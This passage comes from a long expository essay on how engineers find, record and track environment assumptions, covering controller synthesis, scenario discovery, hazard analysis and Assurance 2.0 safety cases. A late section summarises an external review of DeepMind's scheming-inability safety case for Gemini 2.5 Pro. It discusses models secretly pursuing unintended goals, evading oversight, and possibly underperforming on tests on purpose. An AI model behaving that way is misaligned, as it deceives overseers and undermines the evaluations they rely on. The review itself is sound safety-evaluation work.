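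If the engineers have made no claim in the model about when wheels are certain to turn, O\* is consistent with the model and stays on the list as an obstacle with no known cause. That gives somebody a reason to ask what else could stop a wheel from turning, and a pilot may know the answer. But if the engineers have written their own version of D4, that wheels turn on a moving aircraft whenever they are out and unblocked, O\* contradicts the model and they discard it. O1 and O2 then pass the completeness test, and the engineers can validly prove from the model that nothing else can go wrong.

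Properties like D4 therefore deserve more suspicion than properties like D1. An engineer can defend D1 with one fact about wheels, but to defend D4 she needs to know everything that could stop them. Even the full model covers only the wheels, so it would not have been enough at Warsaw, where the reversers stayed locked because there was too little weight on the left landing gear.

### Computing an assumption from an impossible specification

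Engineers can also derive assumptions from a specification alone. In reactive synthesis, software takes a specification and builds a controller to meet it. A specification is realisable if some controller can meet it whatever the environment does. When a specification is unrealisable, a common reason is that the engineers left out something about the environment. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, showed how to take an unrealisable specification φ and compute an assumption ψ such that "if ψ, then φ" is realisable.

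Their main example is a simplified version of a hardware specification that had puzzled them. The environment can send two signals, *request* and *cancel*, and the controller can send one, *grant*. The specification has two rules:

- After every request, the controller must eventually send a grant.
- If *cancel* or *grant* is on, *grant* must be off in the next step.

This is impossible if the environment always sends *cancel*, because the controller can never send a grant. Chatterjee and colleagues consider several assumptions that might help.

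| Assumption about the environment | Is it enough? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| *Cancel* is never on | Yes | A controller built on this would simply ignore *cancel* |
| However long one waits, *cancel* will be off again at some point | Yes | Restricts the environment even when there are no requests |
| *Cancel* is off at the moment of each request or at some point afterwards | No | The environment can keep to this and still defeat the controller |
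| *Cancel* is off at some point after each request | Yes | Restricts the environment even after a grant |
| At some point after each request, *cancel* is off or *grant* is on | Yes | Drops the restriction once the controller has sent a grant |

The third assumption looks almost the same as the fourth, but it lets the environment leave *cancel* off only at the moment of the request and then send it for ever. If the controller sends a grant in the next step, the environment can make a second request in that step, again with *cancel* off, and then send *cancel* for ever, so the second request never gets a grant. An engineer reading the two assumptions could easily miss this difference, which is a good reason to check them with software.

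Chatterjee and colleagues compute an assumption by treating the specification as a game in which the controller and the environment take turns. Their algorithm first finds every position from which the two players could still satisfy the specification if they cooperated, and forbids the environment any move that leaves this set. It then adds requirements, each of which obliges the environment to keep making a certain move if it keeps getting the chance. Finding the smallest set of such requirements is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The algorithm instead finds a set in which every requirement is necessary, though a smaller set may exist.

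*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes a more gradual approach. If a specification is unrealisable, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of behaving that defeats every controller. In the example, the counterstrategy is to send *cancel* forever. Software computes the counterstrategy and proposes assumptions that would each rule it out. After one of them is added, the software looks for another counterstrategy, and this repeats until some controller can satisfy the specification. An engineer can also show a counterstrategy to someone who knows the environment and ask whether it could really happen.

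### Assumptions that are useless or untrue

Some assumptions make a specification realisable but are useless. The simplest is "false", because "if false, then φ" is true whatever the controller does. Others are harder to spot. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a controller that must keep a signal called *out* on until the environment sends *in*. The specification is unrealisable because *in* may never come. If the engineers add the assumption that *out* will be off at some point, the controller can break that assumption by keeping *out* on for ever, and then it no longer has to meet the specification.

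The earlier contract lapsed because the weather and the pilots' decisions made its assumption false. A controller can also make an assumption false itself and so escape its obligations. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) rules this out by requiring assumptions to be "ensurable", meaning that the environment can keep them true whatever the controller does.

Engineers can also test for the problem before they build a controller. The robot software in *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) temporarily replaces the controller's task with an impossible one, so the controller can succeed only by forcing the environment to break an assumption. If the controller can do that, the software reports which assumptions are responsible. The software still builds the controller if asked, so someone has to act on the warning.

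Engineers normally want the weakest assumption that is sufficient, because it restricts the environment least, but there may be no single weakest one. Chatterjee and colleagues give a specification that a controller can meet either by keeping *out* on until signal A arrives or by keeping it off until signal B arrives. Assuming that A will arrive is sufficient, and so is assuming that B will. Assuming only that one of them will arrive is not, because the controller has to choose at the start without knowing which. Engineers therefore have to pick one of the two stronger assumptions, and they need knowledge of the real environment to determine which is true.

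To make that judgment, they need to understand the software's output. Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm found an assumption for the *request* and *cancel* example that they could not write as a formula in the usual logic, so they drew it as a diagram of states. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) says more generally that generated assumptions should be simple enough for users to understand and evaluate.

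*Static Analysis Under Non-Deterministic Program Assumptions* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by having users supply a finite list of candidate assumptions about a program. The software then finds which combinations are enough to prove everything the users want to prove. These assumptions are easy to read because people wrote them, but the software cannot find an assumption that nobody listed.

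The greatest danger is that engineers accept an assumption because the mathematics requires it. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn of this with an example in which two devices on a chip share a communication channel. A controller must eventually give access to each device that requests it, never to both at once, and to neither while the channel is locked. A third party can lock the channel at any time, so the specification is unrealisable. Adding the assumption that nobody ever locks the channel makes the specification realisable, even though the engineers' own description of the system includes a third party that can lock it.

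When the third party does lock the channel, the assumption fails and the controller's guarantees lapse. Georgescu and colleagues describe an earlier method that repaired the specification by dropping two things: the assumption, and the rule against giving access while the channel is locked. The repaired controller ignores the lock. They point out that either of two weaker assumptions would have preserved every guarantee:

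- nobody locks the channel while a device has access to it;
- every lock eventually ends.

They developed a method that searches for such alternatives and report that it preserved all the original guarantees in their case studies. But it starts from an observed violation, so it helps engineers recover from a false assumption rather than find it in advance. The choice between the two alternatives also depends on how the third party behaves, which nobody can deduce from the specification.

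### Finding the region where a plan fails

Most plans are too complicated to write in logic, but planners may still be able to simulate them. In scenario discovery, they run a simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and mark the runs in which the plan fails. They then look for a simple description of the range of input values that contains most of the failures. Scenario discovery is often part of a wider approach called robust decision making, which RAND has applied to choosing a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies to reduce greenhouse gas emissions.

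Suppose a town plans to rely on one reservoir for the next 30 years. The planners are unsure how much rainfall will decline and how much the population will grow. They choose five values for each and simulate every combination. The town runs out of water in ten of the 25 runs.

| Fall in rainfall | No growth | 10% growth | 20% growth | 30% growth | 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – |
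| 10% | – | – | – | – | Fails |
| 20% | – | – | – | Fails | Fails |
| 30% | – | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 40% | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Planners judge a region by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that are inside the region. Density is the share of runs inside the region that are failures.

| Region | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
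|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes are at least 30% | 4 | 4 | 4/10 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Both changes are at least 20% | 9 | 8 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/9 = 89% |
| Both changes are at least 10% | 16 | 10 | 10/10 = 100% | 10/16 = 63% |

The smallest region contains only failures but misses most of them, while the largest contains every failure along with six runs in which the plan works. Planners usually have to trade one measure against the other. With many inputs, they need software to find good regions. A common algorithm starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal raises the density most.

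The planners can turn any of these regions into an assumption by negating it. The middle region becomes "rainfall will not fall by 20% or more while the population grows by 20% or more". That region's coverage is 80%, so the assumption leaves out two of the ten failures. If rainfall falls by 40% and the population grows by 10%, the assumption is true but the town still runs out of water.

Coverage and density correspond roughly to the two properties Chatterjee and colleagues want in an assumption. An assumption with 100% coverage is enough to prevent failure in every run, and one with 100% density rules out only runs in which the plan fails. Chatterjee and colleagues require the first and then get as close as they can to the second. Users of scenario discovery often accept less than full coverage to get an assumption they can explain in a sentence. That may suit a town council comparing plans,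 but it is risky in a safety argument, where a single uncovered failure can kill people.

These percentages are shares of runs, not probabilities. The planners ran every combination once, although a 40% fall in rainfall may be much less likely than a 10% fall. The results also depend on which inputs the planners varied. If a city upstream starts to draw water from the same river, the reservoir could run dry even with normal rainfall and no growth. The simulation has no input for this, so the city's use is zero in every run.

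### "Have you thought of everything?"

In *Ontological Analysis*, the computer scientist Ladkin (2005) calls the general problem the completeness question: "Have you thought of everything?" and, if so, how do you know? He argues that a team cannot answer it with common hazard analyses such as HAZOP. In a HAZOP, the team takes each property of each part of a design, such as the flow in a pipe, and considers what would happen if that property went beyond what the designers intended. The team can't tell whether it started with all the parts and properties.

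Ladkin's own method, ontological analysis, begins with that list. An ontology in this sense is an inventory of the things in a system. The method works as follows:

1. The analysts describe the system in the simplest way they can.
2. They list every object in the description, its properties and its relations to other objects. These names form a small logical language, L.
3. They go through L with a technique such as HAZOP to list every accident and hazardous event that it can express.
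4. They work out the causes of each event, choose a countermeasure, and analyse the system again with the countermeasure in place.
5. They add a little detail to the description, check that the new version still meets the old one, and repeat the process.

In step 4, analysts decide whether something is a cause by considering whether the event would have happened without it. In step 5, they can prove mathematically that each description correctly refines the previous one. If every refinement is correct, they need to ask whether the requirements are complete only for the first description, which is short enough to examine closely.

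Ladkin's group had used such a chain of descriptions to verify a mobile-phone protocol. The first description was a queue, in which messages come out in the order they went in. The proofs connecting it to the protocol filled about 100 pages, but almost any computer scientist can see that a queue is what the users want. Ladkin concedes that other systems may be harder to describe this simply. It is hard, for example, to think of an equally short and obvious description of a safe water supply.

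Thomas's context tables in STPA also list every combination that a chosen vocabulary allows. Ladkin's analysts develop the vocabulary as part of the analysis, extending it in small steps. At each step they can ask what a new object, such as a sensor, introduces.

The method still needs careful work. *Ontological Hazard Analysis* describes how a student turned the results into a fault tree. This confirmed that the conversion was feasible, but the researchers say they would not necessarily trust the tree.

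### The door interlock

Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which explains STPA, includes the example of an interlock that cuts the power when somebody opens a door, to keep people from touching a live power source. According to Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, the MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson (not the Jackson who wrote *The meaning of requirements*) used formal analysis to show that the book's hazard analysis of this example was incomplete. He raised the matter in 2010 on a University of York mailing list for safety engineers, under the title "software hazard analysis not useful?". Jan Sanders then applied ontological analysis to the example and found features that Daniel Jackson had also missed.

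Daniel Jackson (2010), in *how to prevent disasters*, a talk he gave a few weeks later, works through the interlock. His method is close to the scheme W, S ⊢ R. After writing down all three parts, he uses a program called Alloy to search for a case in which the assumptions and specification hold but the requirement fails. He begins with four statements about the world outside the controller:

- when the door opens, a sensor stops reporting that it is closed;
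- when the door closes, it covers the power source;
- when the switch turns off, the power source is no longer live;
- nobody can touch the power source unless it is exposed.

Alloy found a counterexample because the model allowed the system to start with the power on and the source exposed. He added two statements to rule this out. Alloy then found a case in which someone opens the door and touches the source before the controller cuts the power, so he added the assumption that nobody touches the source within one step of opening the door. After that, Alloy found no more counterexamples within the range of cases it searched.

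The last assumption is about how fast people move. It is probably true if a step lasts a few milliseconds, but someone moving quickly could violate it if the controller is slow. An engineer can remove a counterexample by adding an assumption, changing the design or settling for a weaker requirement. Adding an assumption takes one line in the model, but someone then has to make sure that it is true of real doors and people.

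This episode is weak evidence about which method is better. Daniel Jackson's slides cite Leveson's book as a source of the interlock problem but do not compare his findings with hers, so they don't establish which of these gaps, if any, her analysis had. Ladkin does not describe what Sanders found or how much it mattered. Ladkin also invented the method that comes out best in his account, and Sanders could start from what others had already found. The episode does show that three competent people or teams can analyse a door, a switch and a sensor and produce different lists.

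Formal analysis has also found unstated assumptions in real equipment. Daniel Jackson and his students examined the software of a cancer treatment centre that uses proton beams, and found that it relied on patients having unique names to identify them. That assumption can fail without anything breaking, if two people called John Smith need treatment at the same time.

### What a proof of completeness covers

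An analysis has relative completeness if it finds every case that can be expressed in a given model or vocabulary. Ladkin thinks analysts should define such a criterion, show that they have met it, and then try to describe what it does not cover. He finds it odd that people call completeness impossible when hazard analysis teams spend so much time discussing it.

Two other members of the mailing list were unconvinced. Paul Bennett thought that completeness might be hard to prove but that engineers only had to use their best efforts and accepted techniques. Drew Rae objected that the approach works only if one can build a complete causal model of the system and keep it accurate. Ladkin replied that, as far as he knew, neither had tried his method. He added that people had dismissed formal methods as impractical for 30 years, yet several firms now routinely delivered software that was demonstrably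 free of run-time errors.

This is a good answer to the charge of impracticality, but it doesn't fully answer Rae. The programming language defines run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, so engineers trying to exclude them start with a complete list. No one can give them such a list for the environment, so they have to choose the terms themselves, and Rae worries about what they leave out and what changes later.

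Daniel Jackson lists what may still be wrong when Alloy finds no flaw. The requirement may be wrong, the model may omit a relevant event, or the search may have been too small. The statements in the model may contradict one another, in which case every requirement follows from them. An assumption about the world may also be untrue. As an example, he shows a picture of two brothers whose family was testing an early microwave oven at home. They used to defeat the door interlock and aim the oven at a plate of eggs, which exploded. Jackson's model includes the assumption they broke, that opening the door changes what the sensor reports, but Alloy takes it as given and cannot check it.

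Relative completeness is still useful because reviewers no longer have to wonder whether the analysts overlooked some combination of known things. They can concentrate on the vocabulary and the statements about the world, which are usually much shorter than the list of combinations. The interlock model has only eight terms: five events (open, close, touch, on and off) and three states (exposed, live and closed). An electrician could read them in a minute and point out that a microwave oven has a capacitor, which can hold a dangerous charge after the power is off. Further searching with Alloy could not have found this hazard, because the model has no term for stored charge.

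## Recording, challenging and tracking assumptions in assurance cases

Once hazard analysis has revealed a danger, somebody has to write it down, decide what to do about it, and check later that the decision still makes sense. Engineers in the car and rail industries, among others, do this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property. When that property is safety, they often call it a safety case. The case uses the results of hazard analysis to explain why anyone should believe the system is safe. Because the engineers have to write out each step, a reviewer can look for steps that rely on an unstated assumption.

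### Claims, argument and evidence

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) use a deliberately tiny example in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. An electrician has installed a new light, and the owner wants to be sure that it is OK. The top claim is that the light is OK, and the three subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK. Each subclaim needs evidence, such as the result of a test on the switch. The argument explains why the evidence establishes each subclaim, and why the subclaims together establish the top claim.

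The light also needs electricity from the grid, and nothing the electrician installed can guarantee that. The owner therefore relies on the environment assumption that the grid will supply power whenever somebody turns on the light.

Engineers usually draw an assurance case's argument as a tree, and many use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Bloomfield and Rushby proposed another method, Assurance 2.0, in 2020.

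| | GSN | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineers want to establish | A goal | A claim |
| Why the lower statements establish the upper one | A strategy | An argument node with a written justification |
| Test results, analyses and so on | A solution | Evidence |
| An assumption | An oval marked "A", attached to the goal or strategy that relies on it | A claim with nothing beneath it, marked as an assumption |

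In both notations, an assumption is a claim for which the engineers deliberately offer no evidence. The software for Assurance 2.0 gives every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree. If the engineers mark that claim as an assumption, the software counts it as true, so a single mark can turn an incomplete case into a complete one. The engineers are supposed to write a justification, but the software cannot check whether it is a good one.

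Ending a branch in an assumption can be legitimate, because every argument has to stop somewhere. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows a branch to end in evidence, an assumption, an accepted risk or a reference to another completed case. The electrician can't prove anything about the grid, so an assumption is the right place to stop, and recording it lets the owner decide whether to buy a generator. But a reviewer shouldn't treat the assumption as evidence just because it appears beside evidence at the bottom of the tree.

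Small doubts about assumptions also add up. If doubt is 1 minus confidence, the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about everything it rests on. If a case relies on ten assumptions and the engineers are 98% confident in each, the doubt about the top claim could be as high as 10 × 2% = 20%, even if all the evidence is perfect.

### Where unstated assumptions hide

If a light's bulb, switch and wiring are OK, the light is probably OK. Logicians call this step inductive because the three subclaims only make the top claim likely, whereas in a deductive step the subclaims guarantee it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want engineers to make every step deductive if they can, so that "doubts have nowhere to hide".

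The engineers close the gap by adding an extra premise, called a side claim. For the light, the side claim is that nothing except the bulb, the switch and the wiring could stop the light from working. Hardly anyone would write this down unprompted, but once it is written, somebody will probably point out that a power cut could also stop the light.

Sometimes engineers can see that a step has a gap but not what would fill it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they add a side claim such as "something missing here" and leave it without evidence. The claims above it then stay unsupported until somebody deals with the gap. This lets the engineers record that an unstated assumption exists before anybody knows what it is.

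Assumptions can also go unstated between a piece of evidence and the claim it is meant to support. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a system whose developers use random tests to show that it is reliable, as some nuclear safety cases do. The developers have to claim that the system passed a certain number of tests in succession and that they observed no other failures, because almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts the failures along the way. Even then, the tests provide little evidence of reliability in use unless they resemble the demands the system will face, and that resemblance is an assumption about its environment.

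To find such gaps, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true, and how likely it would be if C were false. One measure that they discuss is

(P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C))

where P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and P(E | ¬C) is its probability if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim.

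In their example, the claim is that the test oracle, the means of judging whether each test result is correct, works properly. The evidence is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. If that evidence had a probability of 0.9 with a good oracle and 0.1 with a bad one, the measure would be 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8. But if the requirements have changed since then, an oracle that is wrong about the new ones could have done just as well on the old ones, so both probabilities might be 0.9, and the measure would be 0. The developers had been assuming that the requirements were the same. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating these numbers, since asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false can be enough to expose the assumption.

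### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step. A reviewer of an Assurance 2.0 case can attach one to any part of the tree. It may start as a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here". Until somebody investigates it, the claim it affects and everything that depends on that claim are unsupported.

In the light example, the defeater is the objection to the side claim that the owner wants the light to keep working, not just to work now. The engineers investigate and find that the objection is right, because they had written "OK" and taken it to mean "OK today". Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the revised case specify how long the light has to last after the electrician leaves and how much the owner will use it.

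If the engineers find that a defeater is wrong, they refute it with a separate argument. They can keep both the defeater and the refutation in the case as commentary, so that a later engineer with the same concern can see the answer. GSN also has an extension for recording challenges, but it leaves more to expert judgment, including how far the effects of a successful challenge spread.

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish exploratory defeaters, which can be any reason for doubt, from exact defeaters, which directly negate a claim, such as "the light is not OK". The two kinds have different effects on the claim they challenge.

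| If the defeater is | An exploratory defeater makes the claim | An exact defeater makes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | Unsupported | False |
| Not yet settled | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| False | Whatever it would be without the defeater | True |

An exploratory defeater can't show that a claim is false, because a bad argument may still have a true conclusion. Even if the electrician's test of the switch was worthless, the switch may still be fine. Refuting an exploratory defeater removes one objection, but the claim still needs its own evidence.

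With exact defeaters, engineers can build a whole case out of refutations, a method called eliminative argumentation. Bloomfield and colleagues trace it to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting every reason it might be false. For the light, the engineers start from "the light is not OK", list the possible reasons, and refute each one.

This still relies on the hidden assumption. To conclude that the light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are not faulty, the engineers must assume that nothing else could stop it, which is the same side claim as before. The advantage is psychological. People building a case for a system tend to notice evidence that supports it, and eliminative argumentation requires them to think of ways it could go wrong. They are more likely to mention power cuts if asked why the light might not work.

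### A trial at CERN

In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) applied eliminative argumentation to a protection system for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The collider accelerates beams of particles that carry enough energy to damage it. The protection system monitors for problems and, if necessary, diverts the beams into a large block of graphite. Three engineers from a Canadian safety company and a doctoral student built the assurance case from public documents. The work took about 92 working days, including internal review.

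The case has 506 nodes, of which 105 are defeaters (doubts) and only one is an assumption. The protection system relies on other assumptions too, but the team seems to have recorded many of them as defeaters. For example, the equipment that absorbs a diverted beam can cope with a beam of normal density but doesn't control the density, so for its designers, normal density is an assumption about the environment. The team recorded the defeater that the beam might be abnormal, and looked for the part of the protection system that dealt with it. Writing an assumption as a defeater can keep its content while giving somebody a question to answer.

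The team found ten relevant defeaters that the public documents did not explain in detail, and CERN's experts confirmed them. The experts also identified six that the team had missed: two that it had dismissed as irrelevant, three that it had written as claims, and one that was entirely new. Viger and colleagues calculate that the team found 102 of 108 relevant defeaters, or 94%. But the 108 include only the defeaters that the team or the experts thought of. The experts were also commenting on a finished case, which may have directed their attention to what was already in it. The 94% is therefore evidence that the team missed few of the defeaters that CERN's experts knew of, but it does not measure how many others both groups missed.

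### When to stop looking

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a comprehensive search for defeaters. One objection is that such a search has no natural end, because anyone can always think of another "what if". *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* concedes that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will find every relevant defeater.

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) use indefeasibility, a term from the theory of knowledge, as the "stopping criterion" for both building and evaluating an assurance case. Engineers can stop when they have dealt with every reasonable doubt so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision.

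The criterion allows some doubt to remain. Suppose engineers design a spacecraft to tolerate two faults and have good evidence that it won't have more than two on any expected mission. A third fault is still possible. The engineers can estimate how likely it is and how bad the result would be, and then either change the design or accept the risk. If they accept it, they record it as a residual risk, with their reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby care that somebody has made this decision consciously.

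In the logic of an assurance case, a residual risk is a negated assumption. Engineers can record "the power will not fail" as an assumption, which the software counts as true, or "the power may fail" as a residual risk, which it counts as false. The top claim gets the same value either way. But recording a residual risk seems better for safety, because the engineers have to explain why its likelihood and consequences make it tolerable. With an assumption, it is easier to overlook what happens if the power does fail.

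The reply works well against trivial objections, because engineers can set aside a doubt that is not credible or would not affect the decision. It is much weaker against doubts that nobody has thought of. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that a case is no longer indefeasible if there may be doubts its builders don't know about. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every case about the outside world. Bloomfield and colleagues later acknowledged that a judgment of indefeasibility may rest on hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect", so engineers may not be fully confident in that judgment. Their criterion describes the result of a finished search, but a team that has only run out of ideas could sincerely say that it has met the criterion.

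One precaution is to involve people with different ideas. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the system is unsafe. This team's job is easier in one respect, because it needs only one strong defeater to succeed, but it may spend time on objections that have little to do with the original argument.

### Defeaters from language models

A language model can produce a long list of possible defeaters in seconds. The list may include some that the engineers have missed, but it can also include plausible nonsense. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) asked developers to judge the defeaters a model had generated for two industrial cases, one nuclear and one automotive. In a talk with the same title, Viger (2025) added results from a study in which eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance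 cases.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of 171 generated defeaters that the cases' developers confirmed as reasonable doubts or errors | 25% |
| Generated defeaters that specified what the problem was, where it was and why it mattered | About 52% |
| Generated defeaters that were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair | About 5% |
| Generated defeaters that practitioners added to their cases | About 32% |
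| Defeaters that only the practitioners found | About 23% |
| Defeaters that only the model found | About 30% |

The developers had to read about four suggestions for each one they confirmed. The last two rows are more encouraging, because they suggest that people and models overlook different things. They also show that the model missed at least 23% of the defeaters in the study. The true share is probably higher, since nobody can count the defeaters both the practitioners and the model missed. Viger doesn't report how many suggestions repeated something already in the case, though engineers have to read those too.

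Viger argues that using a language model to suggest defeaters is fairly safe, because an invented defeater creates false doubt instead of false confidence. That is true of each defeater on its own, but a team that has worked through a hundred suggestions may feel it has searched thoroughly and do less thinking of its own.

Graydon and Lehman (2025) have the same worry in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. The two NASA researchers surveyed 14 works on language models and assurance cases, eight of which tested how well the models performed. Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers published before the models' training ended,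 so the models might have been repeating text from their training data. The examples were also far smaller than a real safety case. They conclude that no study had yet shown the models to be effective.

They also ask whether searching for defeaters adds anything to an ordinary hazard analysis, since some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are hazards or causes that the analysis should have found anyway. They suggest a simpler alternative. If models have learned common types of defeater from published examples, engineers could put the same types on a checklist. The models may still be useful, since the practitioners added about a third of the suggestions to their own cases, and more recent models may do better. But even a better model would need to be compared with a checklist in an experiment.

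### What reviewers found in an AI safety case

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, their argument had two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to evade oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge about itself and its surroundings.
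2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to review the argument. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. The table rewords their points as assumptions, though they wrote most of them as criticisms.

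| Assumption | The reviewers' challenge |
|---|---|
| Ordinary oversight prevents people without exceptional stealth from causing severe harm | One faulty change can do enormous damage without any deception |
| Supervising an AI is much like supervising an employee | An AI can work faster and produce more than people can check, and people grow tired of alerts and trust automation too readily |
| The model did its best in the tests | DeepMind gave no proof that it had not underperformed on purpose |
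| The system in use has the same abilities as the one in the tests | Tools, memory and accumulated context might add some |
| "Internal deployment" limits the harm the model can do | Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome |
| A satisfactory result stays valid until the next regular test | Developers are trying to improve some of the same abilities, because they make the product more useful |

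Much of the argument depends on the first assumption. DeepMind's researchers reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

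Both accidents show that someone with access to the right system can do great damage with a single change that passes the usual checks, and a scheming AI might need to get only one such change accepted. They don't show that a saboteur would succeed, because neither was deliberate. CrowdStrike is the better example because its losses were large enough to count as severe harm. DeepMind's paper had not defined the term, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which for financial harm was a loss of more than $1 billion. CrowdStrike's update cost at least an estimated $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, but Knight Capital lost less than $500 million.

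The reviewers also judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly at these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in use. The difference comes mainly from assumptions about how well the tests represent the model's real environment.

DeepMind's researchers had already listed several defeaters to their own argument, and Barrett and colleagues praise them for setting it out so openly. It was unclear whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research, and the reviewers applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers used, so the review is not an independent test of it. The reviewers might have found many of the assumptions without it, since some of their criticisms need no special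 notation. The review does show that outsiders with little access to a developer can find important assumptions in its safety case if the developer publishes the argument.

### Giving each assumption a check and a response

Even if it is reasonable on the day of a test to assume that the result will stay valid until the next regular test, somebody needs to know what would make that assumption unreasonable later. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case explain what model behaviour would invalidate the case.

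Leveson's 2015 paper on leading indicators sets out a more general way to do this. Companies often track indicators that apply across an industry, such as maintenance backlogs. Leveson recommends that they derive indicators from the assumptions behind their own system's safety. For each indicator, they would record the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. The Bhopal disaster illustrates why all four entries matter. The record below reconstructs what the plant's managers might have written.

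| Entry | A possible record for Bhopal |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Refrigeration keeps the stored chemical cold |
| How to check it | An alarm sounds if the tank warms up |
| When to check it | Continuously, and again at each audit |
| What to do if it fails | Stop production until the tank is cold again, and have somebody outside the plant confirm it |

The auditors in the real audit found most of what was wrong, but the audit failed as a safeguard because nobody was required to respond to the findings. The alarm failed because staff adjusted it instead of the tank. A useful record would therefore also specify who may change an alarm threshold, and that shouldn't be the people the alarm inconveniences.

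Leveson distinguishes this continuing check of assumptions from signposts, a term she borrows from assumption-based planning. Engineers choose signposts during design, for changes they can foresee, and prepare a response to each. The arrival of a faster airliner could be a signpost for a collision-avoidance system. Assumption checking continues throughout operation, and the people who do it also have to notice changes that nobody foresaw. An organisation that watches only for its signposts could miss a habit that spreads gradually, such as controllers working alone at night.

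### Indicators tied to a safety case

Developers who follow UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, define safety performance indicators, each of which links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its self-driving car can brake in time when another driver cuts in, and assumes that drivers who cut in leave a gap of at least five metres. The developer could measure the gaps on real roads and set a limit on how many may be shorter than that. If the number exceeds the limit, the case no longer supports the claim, even if the car has not hit anybody.

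This gives developers a chance to act before a crash, but only for claims and assumptions that they have written down. If a car has a near miss while every indicator is within its limits, the case probably relies on an assumption that nobody recorded, or one of the thresholds is wrong. Engineers who investigate only breached thresholds would miss these problems.

At CERN, Viger and colleagues looked for indicators in their finished case, focusing on its residual risks and undeveloped branches. CERN's experts said they were already tracking the corresponding measurements, but the exercise linked those measurements to specific doubts, so an engineer who sees an unusual value can find which part of the argument it affects.

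Without such connections, more data may not help. According to Leveson, the Space Shuttle programme collected about 600 metrics a month. No manager could investigate every change in so many figures, and anyone who wanted reassurance could probably find a few that were improving. A shorter list is safer if each figure tracks a load-bearing and vulnerable assumption and somebody has the authority to act when the figure changes.

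If acting on an indicator means changing the system, somebody then has to update the case. Viger points out that a case can have thousands of connected nodes, and a small change to the system may affect distant parts of the argument. For example, a software update that lets a car drive at night could undermine a claim about pedestrians that rests on daylight tests. Viger also tried using language models to find the affected nodes. In a preliminary evaluation, the models did well at tightly limited changes, such as replacing every instance of one standard argument with another. It was not yet clear which other changes they could handle, and an affected node that a model misses would keep its old evidence and still look supported.

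## How much hazard analyses miss, and how to estimate the rest

An assurance case can track only the assumptions and doubts that somebody has found, so a reviewer needs a rough estimate of how many are missing. Researchers have measured omissions by comparing lists of hazards with existing knowledge, the lists of rival teams, accident reports and, in one study, a real accident that the analysts did not know about. The results depend heavily on which comparison they chose.

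### Checking lists against existing knowledge

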